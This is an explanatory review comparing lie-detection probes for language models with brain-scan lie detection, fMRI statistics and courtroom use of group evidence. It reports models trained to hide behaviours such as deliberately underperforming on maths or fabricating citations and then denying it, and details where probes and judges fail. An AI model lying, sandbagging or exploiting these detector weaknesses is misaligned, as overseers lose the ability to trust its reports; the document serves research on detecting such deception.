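In the persona-belief case, the prompt has the model play Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. A probe that tracks Nora's beliefs will classify the answer 42 as the lie.

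The compliance test pairs a correct answer that breaks a formatting instruction with a wrong answer that follows it. The model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". This table gives the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes, with the role-play test in the last column.

| Probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Both replies under the character's prompt |
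|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play scenarios | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.819 |
| Did-You-Lie | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| DolusChat, paired true and false replies | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.901 |
| New probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

Every earlier probe scored below chance on at least one of the three tests, nearly always on compliance. The DolusChat probe's AUROC of 0.032 means it rated "[11]" as more honest than "(13)" in about 97 per cent of comparisons. Developers train models both to be honest and to follow instructions, and the team suspects that this has linked dishonesty with disobedience in the activations. If so, a probe might give a low dishonesty score to a model that lied when told to, and a high one to a model that disobeyed to tell the truth.

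The new probe's training data broke this link. The researchers used simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and added questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. They supplied both possible answers to each question and labelled each answer as true or false. The obedient answer was always the false one, so obedience could not serve as a sign of honesty. The added questions seem to account for most of the improvement, since a nearly identical probe trained without them scored 0.105 on compliance.

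This remedy is easier than the correction that Lee and colleagues applied to selfishness in brain scans, because the researchers could write whatever training examples they needed. But both methods work only on confounds that someone has thought of. Von Klinski and colleagues say the perfect scores are unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove the confounds that the tests measure. The role-play result is more impressive because the training data contained no characters of that kind. Still, the new probe had trouble with some fictional worlds. On Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was 0.693 when both replies followed the wizard's prompt.

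Even a probe that passes all three tests can be unreliable. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe scored at least 0.99 on each of them but only 0.171 when both role-play replies followed the character's prompt. The researchers infer that there are other confounds they have not identified. Their conversations were all short and concerned facts that a reference book could settle, which makes them easier cases than a model that denies having a secret goal.

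### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues compared models told to lie with models trained to lie. For the first group, they used 31 open-weight models (whose internals anyone can download) with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, through direct orders, role-play or pressure. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged. The researchers kept only questions the model could answer correctly, as they did when training their own probe.

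They tested four detectors: a probe built to Goldowsky-Dill's design, the Did-You-Lie probe, Pacchiardi's unrelated questions and a judge. The judge, another language model (GPT-5.5 Pro), read the reply and any reasoning the tested model had written beforehand, but did not see the prompt that encouraged lying. It rated its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a detection.

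All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is mildly encouraging, because more capable models might have been harder to catch. But nobody had trained the models to evade these detectors, and they had no particular reason to.

For the second group, the team built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. They wrote a prompt describing the behaviour, collected a model's responses under it, and had another model make small edits for consistency. Then they removed the prompt and trained the original model on the edited responses, including its written reasoning. The 13 included models that fabricated citations about AI safety, deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, or assumed that every user was a woman. Each model reasoned openly about its behaviour before answering, then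 denied it in the answer. The researchers asked each model about its hidden behaviour and also asked similar questions that it had no reason to lie about. For instance, they asked a model that concealed its belief about the user's gender whether it knew the user's age.

These are median results for the three detectors that do not use the written reasoning. The figures for instructed lies come from the two base models that the team used to build the organisms.

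| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The training explains only part of the drop. Cooney and colleagues also prompted one of the base models to know the user's gender and deny it. On these instructed lies, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions were already close to chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51. Those two detectors seem unable to handle this kind of lie, whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed lies, so for that probe the training does appear to have caused the drop.

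The judge was the most accurate detector on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, although it had scored 0.97 and 0.95 on instructed lies from the two base models. Its lead over the probes is partly an artefact, because the researchers had discarded every response in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. That left only lies that a careful reader of the reasoning could probably catch. The judge also depends on written reasoning. It scored 0.53 on instructed lies from Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning separately. Since the judge works from words alone, its success is not evidence for internal readings.

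### Finding out what a model believes

In the brain-scan experiments, researchers could be fairly sure what the volunteers believed, because someone who has just hidden a ring in a locker knows where it is. With a language model, researchers usually have to infer the belief from what the model says at other times. Goyal and colleagues explain that Liars' Bench counts a reply as an instructed lie if the model was prompted to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

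This is reasonable for simple facts but less so for harder questions. In the harm-pressure choice setting, the questions concern subjects such as biosecurity. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the official answers for the Llama replies. It disagreed with the official answer for 34 per cent of the replies labelled as lies and 13 per cent of those labelled honest. The checking model could also be wrong, and the team is unsure how much this affects published results.

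A model trained to lie may not believe that what it says is false. Suppose researchers train a model to claim that the sky is green. It may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case the claim is a lie. But the training may have changed its belief, or only taught it to produce those words in response to that question, with no belief involved. In either of those cases, a probe that finds no lie would be right. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The makers of one family said that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", meaning deliberately underperforming.

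The team therefore tested whether its own models used their hidden beliefs in situations their training had not covered. One question asked for a French translation of a message about going to the bakery. In French, "I went" is spelled differently for a man and a woman, so the translation reveals what the model assumes about the user. On such questions, the models behaved as if they held the intended belief in 60 per cent of cases when built from one base model and 78 per cent when built from the other. The figure for the comparable male-user model from Liars' Bench was 49 per cent. Even a model with a firm belief would not reach 100 per cent, because it could answer many of the questions without using the belief. These results make it more plausible that the models were lying, but they can't establish what a model believed when it made a particular denial.

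Testing a lie detector is also circular, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda described in 2025. Researchers need replies that they know to be lies, but to know that a reply is a lie, they must show that the model believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier pointed out how hard it is to elicit a model's beliefs at all.

In practice, Cooney and colleagues say, this restricts researchers to lies that at least one method can already expose. A model that hid its belief in its reasoning, its translations and everything else it wrote would never get into the test set, though it would be the most worrying kind. Its absence could make detectors look better than they are, while mislabeled replies, such as reflexes marked as lies, can make them look worse. The fall from 0.85 to 0.52 is therefore a warning about these detectors, but not a precise estimate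 of how they would do on a model that learned to lie during ordinary training.

Role-play makes it even harder to define what a model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character the model is playing. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because the user receives the same false information either way. Cooney and colleagues allow that a model may sincerely adopt its character's beliefs, in which case a flat-earther's reply would not be a lie. The two teams could therefore disagree about whether a probe that did not flag that reply had made a mistake. The broader definition seems better for a system meant to protect users from falsehoods. But using it to determine what a model believes requires assuming that the assistant's answers reveal the beliefs of the whole model, and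 nobody has shown that they do.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception, because a speaker can mislead someone without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could do this reliably, particularly after seeing a few examples. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements were significantly worse at detecting these misleading replies than at detecting lies. This is expected, since these probes are trained to detect falsehood and the replies contain none. Berger suggests training probes on misleading dialogue and searching the activations for the model's representations of other people's beliefs.

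## Control tests on subjects with nothing to find

In a negative control, researchers run their whole analysis on a subject known to lack the state they are looking for. If the analysis still reports that state, the same report about a real subject is weak evidence. Such controls are useful because it is hard to prove that a model believes what it is supposed to be hiding, but easy to find a subject that has no beliefs. The best-known negative control in brain imaging used a fish. The innocent volunteers in the sabotage experiment also served as a negative control, and the scan wrongly flagged 10 of the 15 as guilty.

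### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, 2009). They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. They used standard software to compare the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 showed a significant difference at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

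At a threshold of p < 0.001, noise alone should pass a single test less than once in a thousand tries. But the software tests every voxel separately, and a scan of a whole human brain has roughly 50,000 voxels at a common resolution, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. If the tests are independent, 50,000 × 0.001 gives about 50 false hits in a brain where nothing relevant is happening. This is the problem of multiple comparisons. The same calculation gives about 8 false hits for the salmon. The 16 found are less surprising given that neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false hits tend to come in clumps.

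The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false hit in 50,000 tests below 5 per cent, each voxel would need a p-value below one in a million. That is stricter than necessary when neighbouring voxels are correlated, so it also misses real effects. Researchers usually prefer methods that allow for the correlation, or that limit the expected share of false hits among the voxels they report. Bennett and colleagues tried one method of each type, and no voxels remained significant, even when they relaxed the limit from 5 to 25 per cent.

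Bennett told Live Science that he wanted to persuade the minority of researchers who skipped the correction for multiple comparisons to start using it. The site's article, *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, also mentions bloggers who thought the fish was still thinking or had a soul. In a later journal article on the salmon, Bennett and colleagues say that they are not accusing functional imaging in particular, though people often retell the story as proof that fMRI is worthless. They counted 193 of 260 fMRI studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 that had made the correction, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session who had.

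*What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (Murphy, 2009) brought the study to a legal audience. Its practical advice was to check whether a brain-imaging paper reports corrected results. Murphy added that some researchers considered the corrections too conservative, and that Bennett suggested publishing both corrected and uncorrected results.

A dead salmon is also a very easy control to pass, because it makes no mental effort, follows no instructions and doesn't fear being disbelieved. Scanning one can expose an analysis that mistakes noise for thought. But an analysis that mistakes effort for lying would pass this control and still flag an honest suspect as a liar.

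### Living brains at rest

In *Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson used a more demanding control to test the corrections. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest, invented the timing of a task, and analysed the scans as if the people had been doing it. They ran 3 million of these group analyses with three popular software packages and a permutation test. With the error limit set at 5 per cent, about 5 per cent of the analyses should have found some activity.

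Tests of single voxels stayed within the limit, but *Cluster failure* reports that tests of clusters did not. A cluster test keeps every voxel that passes a preliminary threshold, then checks whether any clump is larger than noise would produce. With a preliminary threshold of p = 0.01, the error rate was 50 per cent or more, as Nichols explains in NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). With p = 0.001, it was much closer to 5 per cent, though almost always above it. The packages assumed that the correlation between voxels fades quickly with distance and that scans are equally smooth everywhere. In real scans, the correlation reaches further and the smoothness varies, so noise makes bigger clumps than the formulas predict. The permutation test avoids these assumptions by repeatedly rearranging the data to see how large clumps get by chance, and it mostly kept to 5 per cent.

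The original paper implied that all of the roughly 40,000 published fMRI studies were in doubt. Nichols regretted that number and made a rough new estimate. He multiplied 40,000 by the estimated shares of papers that contained data (0.80), corrected for multiple comparisons (0.59), used cluster tests (0.79) and set the preliminary threshold at 0.01 or looser (0.24), which gives about 3,500 papers. Even these aren't necessarily wrong, since a strong effect would survive a more accurate test. His calculation also suggests that about 13,000 papers made no correction for multiple comparisons, which seems the larger problem.

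*Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* defends the standard method, arguing that cluster tests fail only when the preliminary threshold is too loose, as their theory predicts. Critics also pointed out that every resting person had been given the same imaginary task, so the "false" activity might have been a real response they shared. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) therefore randomised the task's timing for each person, and the error rates did not fall.

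Some of the permutation test's errors on the resting scans apparently came from bodily processes such as breathing and heartbeat, and went away after the team cleaned the data and used a two-sided test. A control subject has nothing to find only with respect to a particular claim. These people were not doing the imaginary task, but their scans still contained signals from their bodies.

### Seventy teams and one dataset

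Even with sound statistics, the answer may depend on who does the analysis. In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published an experiment in which 70 teams received the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a certain brain region was significantly active in relation to some feature of the task (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*). The teams mostly agreed on four questions and mostly disagreed on the other five, according to Stanford News' *Complex data workflows contribute to reproducibility crisis in science, Stanford scientists say*. The teams had used different software, preprocessing and thresholds, and sometimes different definitions of the same region.

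This experiment measured how much results vary between analysts. It was not a negative control, because nobody knew the right answers. The yes-or-no format probably exaggerates the variability, since two teams can produce almost identical maps and give opposite answers if an effect falls just above one team's threshold and just below the other's. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier reanalysis that also displayed the activity below the threshold and found the teams' maps more consistent than people had realised. That consistency is encouraging for neuroscience, but it doesn't help someone who has to act on a yes-or-no answer.

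Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, has similar disputes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare.

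### Networks that have learned nothing

In interpretability research, the equivalent of the salmon is a neural network with random weights. It turns text into activations as a trained network does, but it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper (December 2025, later revised), collects cases in which standard methods "explained" such networks.

Probes are one example, and sparse autoencoders are another. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks that describe each of a model's activations using a few features from a large set, in the hope that people can recognise what each feature stands for. Researchers have trained them on random networks and found features that looked meaningful. Causal methods, which change something inside the network and measure the effect on the output, have also produced neat explanations of random networks.

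In the paper's demonstration, the team fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomised copy of BERT, an older language model. Some patterns of activation correlated with whether a review was positive or negative at p < 0.05, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. As in the salmon study, the correlations come from running many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and that correction should remove them.

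The probe's success would survive a correction for multiple comparisons, because the probe found real information. Even in a random network, the word "terrible" enters as the same list of numbers each time, and the random layers scramble those numbers without erasing them. A probe can therefore learn which scrambled numbers go with bad reviews, so its success does not show that the network computed the sentiment.

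The remedy is to compare the trained network with randomised ones instead of with guessing. Researchers run the same analysis on B randomised copies and count the number k that score at least as well as the trained network. Then

p = (1 + k) ÷ (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. With only 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1 ÷ 21, just under 0.05. Anyone who repeats the test at every layer also has to correct for the number of tests.

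The team tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing. However, no layer differed significantly from the randomised networks, though the later layers showed a trend towards a difference. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the randomised networks.

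The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from how Pythia-160m, a small language model, represented their names. Here the team kept the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words at the input) and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers this fell to about 38 per cent, and by the final layers the trained network gave clearly better predictions. So the model learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contained, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

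The right control depends on the claim. The shuffled-label test in *From Behavior to Mechanism* guards against a probe that only memorises its examples. A probe on the randomised BERT could pass that test, since the words do predict the sentiment. If a lie-detection probe scored as well on a random network as on a trained one, it would only be using information in the text, and Goyal and colleagues showed how well text alone can identify instructed lies. But a random network, like the salmon, is an easy control to pass. It doesn't follow instructions or play characters, so testing on it can't show whether a probe confuses these with lying. Honest replies from the same trained model, under similar prompts, are a closer equivalent of the innocent suspect.

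### Rival explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure, which the table applies to lie probes.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example with a lie probe |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on accidents of the data or analysis | One layer out of many looks good by luck |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly | No weighted sum of activations separates lies from honest replies |
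| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two probes do equally well on the test data but disagree about a new kind of lie |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researchers measured something other than what they claim | The probe finds information about lying, and its makers say the model uses it |

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and random-network controls catch much of the mismatch between measurement and claim. Non-identifiability is harder to deal with, and it makes the AI problem worse than the one in the salmon study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1.

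Suppose researchers want to know which of two components, A or B, produces a network's output. They switch off B and the network still works perfectly, so A seems to explain the output. If they switch off A instead, B seems to explain it. "Only A matters", "only B matters" and "both matter" all fit these results. If the researchers prefer the simplest explanation, they will rule out the last, which is the true one, and have no way to choose between the other two because A and B are interchangeable.

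The researchers settle it with a different experiment, in which they set the input to 0 but force A to be 1, and the output becomes 1. If only B mattered, the output would have stayed at 0. Doing the same with B rules out the explanation that only A matters. A large network, though, may have many such backup routes, some active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will tell them apart. Until someone finds those interventions, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that still fits.

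Probes have a related problem, because many different weightings can fit the same examples. More interventions don't help much here, because a probe only predicts labels. The paper's remedy is to restrict the kinds of probe allowed, for example by penalising complicated ones.

In other ways, AI researchers have it easier. They can force any component to take any value, which nobody can do to a person. They can also run controls quickly. Testing a copy of a model with one section scrambled takes a single run or less, without any retraining, while nobody can randomise the connections in a suspect's brain. Lan and colleagues list the failure to test against random models or scrambled labels as a known pitfall with an obvious fix.

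### Objections to the statistical approach

Some researchers think that better methods will solve these problems without a new statistical framework. The paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, are in effect statistical remedies. This is a fair description of past improvements, but it doesn't rule out better methods that aren't statistical.

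Realists hold that a network runs one particular algorithm and that the job is to find it. They can accept the argument about identifiability, since they too need evidence that singles out one answer. Others would choose among rival explanations by simplicity, which often helps but fails in cases like A and B. Bordt and colleagues want to treat explanations as descriptive statistics, with no causal claims. That works for describing a network, but a claim that a component performs a particular step is causal and needs support from interventions.

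The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and studies of what human users understand. It does not exempt engineers who judge an explanation purely by its usefulness, because a benchmark with no control and no estimate of uncertainty can also give a good score to a spurious finding, like brain activity in a dead salmon. However, these engineers have a good case against always requiring identifiability, meaning that only one explanation fits the data, since a lie alarm can work without a unique account of how the model lies. Claims about what the model believes do require it, because a rival explanation that fits equally well may imply a different belief.

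## From a difference between groups to a verdict on one case

Even if a brain scan or a probe has passed its control tests, and its readings differ on average between lies and honest answers, a court or a safety team still has to decide about one witness or one reply. The average may not help much with that. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, call the step from group data to a single case group-to-individual inference. They point out that scientists are trained to generalise, whereas trial courts need answers about particular cases.

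Framework evidence describes a general finding, while diagnostic evidence applies that finding to the case at hand. With polygraphs, framework evidence concerns how well they detect deception, and diagnostic evidence concerns whether a particular witness told the truth. If polygraphs did not work in general, nobody could use one to show that the witness was honest. Even if they did, the result for this witness might be too uncertain to use.

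In eyewitness research, for example, many studies show that witnesses make more mistakes when the culprit has a weapon or is of a different race. But almost all researchers in the field agree that they cannot tell whether a particular identification was correct, or even estimate the probability that it was. Most courts therefore let experts explain the research and let the jury judge the witness. Some courts demand more, as in *State v. McLean* (2007), where an appeals court approved the exclusion of an expert who had not interviewed the witnesses or visited the crime scene, and who offered no opinion on whether their identification was reliable.

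Courts are more careful in lawsuits over toxic chemicals. Someone who blames dry-cleaning fluid for their leukaemia must first show that the fluid causes leukaemia at similar doses, and then that it caused theirs. Faigman and colleagues found 17 federal cases that discussed this distinction in substance before the Supreme Court's *Daubert* ruling of 1993, and 512 after it. Even in these cases, judges usually examine the second claim less strictly than the first. In other fields, they tend to let experts testify in whatever way is customary in their profession. Judges have often let firearms examiners testify that a bullet came from one gun and no other, while DNA analysts, whose method is far more powerful, give the probability of a chance match.

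### Two groups that overlap

A little arithmetic shows how a real difference between groups can be nearly useless for judging individuals. Suppose some brain measurement follows a bell curve in patients and in healthy people, with the same spread in each group, and the patients' average is 0.8 standard deviations higher. Psychologists usually call a difference of that size large, and it is close to the pooled heart-rate effect in concealed information tests. Call the difference d, and let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. Then

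AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2) = Φ(0.57) ≈ 0.71

error rate with a threshold halfway between the averages = Φ(−d ÷ 2) = Φ(−0.4) ≈ 0.34

A randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person 71 per cent of the time, and a threshold halfway between the two groups' averages misclassifies 34 per cent of each group. A stricter threshold that wrongly flags only 5 per cent of healthy people identifies just 20 per cent of patients. The halfway threshold would have an error rate of 5 per cent only if the averages were 3.3 standard deviations apart.

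A study of these groups could easily detect the difference. With n people in each group, the expected test statistic is about d × √(n ÷ 2). With 25 people per group it is 2.8, which is significant at p < 0.01. With 100 per group it is 5.7, and a value that large would arise by chance less than once in ten million tries. A larger study would give a smaller p-value, but the threshold would still misclassify 34 per cent of people, because testing more people does not move the two curves apart.

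Even a person with a typical patient's score is hard to classify. If someone scores x standard deviations above the healthy average, the measurement multiplies their odds of illness by e^(d × (x − d ÷ 2)), where d is the gap between the two group averages in standard deviations. At the patients' average, where x and d are both 0.8, that factor is only 1.4. If the probability of illness was 50 per cent before the scan, it is 58 per cent afterwards.

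### Brain scans in psychiatry

Psychiatrists have been trying for about fifty years to use brain differences between groups to diagnose individuals. In 1976, Eve Johnstone and colleagues found that the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were larger in 18 people with schizophrenia than in 8 healthy people. Psychiatrists have since learned a good deal about dopamine and brain networks from thousands of imaging studies. But McCutcheon, Jauhar and Pillinger (2025) conclude in *Why doesn’t neuroimaging work in Psychiatry?* that there is still no reliable tool for diagnosing individual patients or choosing their treatment. Patients differ from healthy people on average, but the two distributions overlap too much for a scan to reliably show which group a person belongs to.

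The *G2i Knowledge Brief* (2017) from the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience gives an example that could easily come up in court. Suppose research links psychopathy to an abnormality in the amygdala. A scan of one person's amygdala still cannot show whether that person is a psychopath, because many psychopaths have normal amygdalae and many people who are not psychopaths have abnormal ones.

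Some clinicians claimed that scans could already help diagnose individual patients. According to *Clinical Applications of Neuroimaging in Psychiatric Disorders* (First, Drevets and colleagues, 2018), the American Psychiatric Association's assembly responded by calling for a position paper, and the association appointed a work group. The group was hopeful about the future but concluded that, for the time being, most of neuroimaging's usefulness was, in First and colleagues' words, "as a research tool only".

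*Functional Neuroimaging in Psychiatry* calls this position a step backwards. It argues that psychiatrists should look at the organ they are treating, as surgeons and cardiologists do. However, a surgeon's scan shows where to operate, and a scan that shows only a slight statistical tendency gives no such guidance. The article also overstates the association's position. It quotes the association's finding that neuroimaging "has yet to have a significant impact" on individual patients, then treats this as a declaration that imaging has no clinical value.

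The association has since become more interested in biological markers. In January 2026 it published five papers on the future of its diagnostic manual, including one on biomarkers, *The Future of DSM* by Cuthbert, Ajilore and colleagues (2026). *APA explores biomarkers' potential to reshape mental health diagnosis*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that the paper describes such markers, including patterns of brain activity, as promising but not validated for routine use.

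Small studies are part of the reason. *Neuroimaging and neurophysiologic biomarkers for diagnosis and prognosis of depressive disorders* (Sowerby, Landsteiner and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs of research published from 2010 to September 2023. The reviewers excluded studies that reported only differences between groups, and still found 441 that tried to diagnose patients or predict how they would fare. Of these, 263 had fewer than 100 participants, and only 9 of the 320 studies on depression had more than 1,000. The reviewers judged clinical use "likely premature".

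Their figures also show that researchers often chose an easy comparison. Of the 201 studies on diagnosing depression, 193 included healthy people, but only 32 included patients with bipolar disorder. A psychiatrist rarely needs a scanner to tell a depressed patient from a healthy volunteer. A scan that distinguished depression from bipolar disorder would be much more useful, because the two can look the same during a depressive episode. Lie detection studies have the same problem when they compare liars with relaxed, honest volunteers rather than with honest people under suspicion.

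Larger samples will give better estimates of how accurate scans are, but may not make the scans much more accurate. McCutcheon and colleagues note that reliable links between individual brains and behaviour remain hard to find, even in studies of thousands of people. They suspect this is partly because of how disorders are diagnosed, since people with the same diagnosis may have different underlying problems, and symptoms overlap between disorders.

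*Artificial intelligence applications in psychoradiology* points out that when researchers score a scan against a psychiatrist's diagnosis, the scan's result can at best match that diagnosis. If the psychiatrist is wrong and the scan is right, the scan is still marked wrong. Researchers who test lie probes face a similar problem when they have to infer a model's beliefs from its other answers.

One solution is to judge scans by how well they predict what happens to patients later. However, a scan before treatment that predicts who will improve may only be identifying people who would have improved on any treatment. McCutcheon and colleagues therefore recommend including scans in randomised trials, which can show whether a scan predicts who does better on one drug than on another.

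### Rules for everyone under eighteen

Group evidence can be enough when the decision concerns a whole group. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court banned the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. Some 17-year-olds are more mature than some adults, so any age limit misclassifies people. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, accepted that the line was arbitrary. One of his reasons for a general rule was that even expert psychologists find it difficult to tell a young offender who is going through a phase from the rare one who will never change.

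*Graham v. Florida* (2010) applied the same reasoning to life sentences without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone. *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) banned mandatory life sentences without parole for juveniles who had killed someone, but a judge may still impose that sentence after considering the individual offender.

These rulings relied less on brain scans than people sometimes suppose. The majority opinion in *Roper* cited studies of adolescent behaviour as confirmation of what "any parent knows", and did not discuss the brain. It also gave weight to the number of states that had already abandoned the death penalty for juveniles. *Graham* briefly noted research showing that parts of the brain involved in controlling behaviour continue to mature through late adolescence. *Miller* added that the scientific evidence had become stronger. The science clearly helped, but the Court also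 had other grounds, and the behavioural studies probably mattered at least as much as the scans.

*Miller* left judges to assess how mature a particular teenager was, a question neuroscience cannot answer. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience says there is no neural signature for maturity. It still expects both sides at a sentencing hearing to offer experts, one testifying that the defendant was immature and the other that he was as mature as an average adult. Research on teenagers in general can still support a presumption against the harshest sentence, a sentence Justice Kagan expected to be uncommon. To judge a particular teenager's maturity, the network suggests that courts may have to rely on people who knew him, such as family and friends.

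A claim about what a defendant could control or intend at the time of a crime is even harder to support, because a later scan shows the brain on the day of the scan. The research also has to be about the behaviour at issue in the case. In *United States v. Carmel* (1986), a man convicted of mail and wire fraud argued that he had been legally insane because compulsive gambling had taken away his self-control. The court excluded his expert evidence. Research on gamblers' control over their gambling did not show that they were unable to stop themselves from committing fraud.

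Faigman and colleagues call this a failure of empirical fit, meaning that the research does not extend to the facts in dispute. They warn of the same failure when researchers have studied only students, or only behaviour in a laboratory. Most brain-scan experiments on lying would be open to both objections. Kraft and Giordano note that defendants often use neuroscience to argue for insanity, diminished capacity or a lighter sentence, while prosecutors have had little success using it to prove guilt.

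### What counts as one case in AI

With people, it is at least clear who the individual is. But an investigation of an AI system might concern a family of models, one checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) or a single reply, and evidence about one of these may not apply to another.

In the 31-model study by Cooney and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the model. The probe built to Goldowsky-Dill's design had a balanced accuracy of 0.64 on the worst model and 0.95 on the best, and the Did-You-Lie probe ranged from 0.68 to 0.93. One probe can work well on a model where the other works poorly. On Gemma 4 31B, the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.95, its joint best result, while the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.68, its joint worst.

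Updates can also change the results. Both probes tend to do better on more capable models, so a developer might expect them to work at least as well after an upgrade. The table gives the study's balanced accuracies for six models and their later versions, each of which had a higher capability score than the earlier one.

| Earlier and later version | Goldowsky-Dill's design | Did-You-Lie |
|---|---|---|
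| Qwen 3 4B, Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.64, then 0.89 | 0.68, then 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.95, then 0.84 | 0.93, then 0.88 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.88, then 0.87 | 0.88, then 0.86 |
| Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 | 0.89, then 0.84 | 0.78, then 0.73 |
| GLM-5, GLM-5.1 | 0.94, then 0.91 | 0.90, then 0.89 |
| MiniMax M2, MiniMax M2.7 | 0.72, then 0.83 | 0.74, then 0.84 |

In four of the six pairs, both probes did worse on the later version, though some declines are tiny and may be noise. The two improvements came with the largest gains in capability, so the general trend may be real but not predict the effect of an ordinary update. Kimi K2.6 had the highest capability score in the study, yet the Did-You-Lie probe did worse on it than on most of the other models.

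Choices in a probe's design that hardly change its median score across models can change its score on one model a lot. Cooney and colleagues also trained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on the more varied instructions from Natarajan's team. The median balanced accuracy fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, but the score fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B and rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B. Asking models whether they had been honest, rather than whether they had lied, lowered the Did-You-Lie probe's median from 0.82 to 0.79, but its score on DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.87 to 0.73.

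Models may also differ in how well they report on themselves. When the team asked Llama 3.3 70B 160 questions about hidden behaviours that nobody had trained it to have, it falsely confessed 31 times. Qwen 3.5 27B did so once and Qwen 3.6 27B four times. Such differences could affect any detector that depends on a model's answer to a question about its own honesty, as the Did-You-Lie probe does.

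Because of such differences, researchers retrain their probes for each model. They often have to, since models differ in how many activations they have. Even if the number is the same, further training may have changed which pattern of activations goes with lying. Retraining lets the probe learn the pattern in the model being studied, much as polygraph examiners compare a person's reactions to some questions with the same person's reactions to others.

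Retraining the probes for each model does not remove the spread, because all the scores above come from probes the team had already retrained this way. It also did not prevent the drop in accuracy on the models the team had trained to lie. The retraining used only simple instructed lies, and someone investigating a suspected hidden goal would have no labelled examples of the model lying about that goal to use instead.

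The brain scans in the sabotage experiment had a similar problem. The method had already passed the ring-and-watch test on each person, but that did not make it reliable for judging the sabotage.

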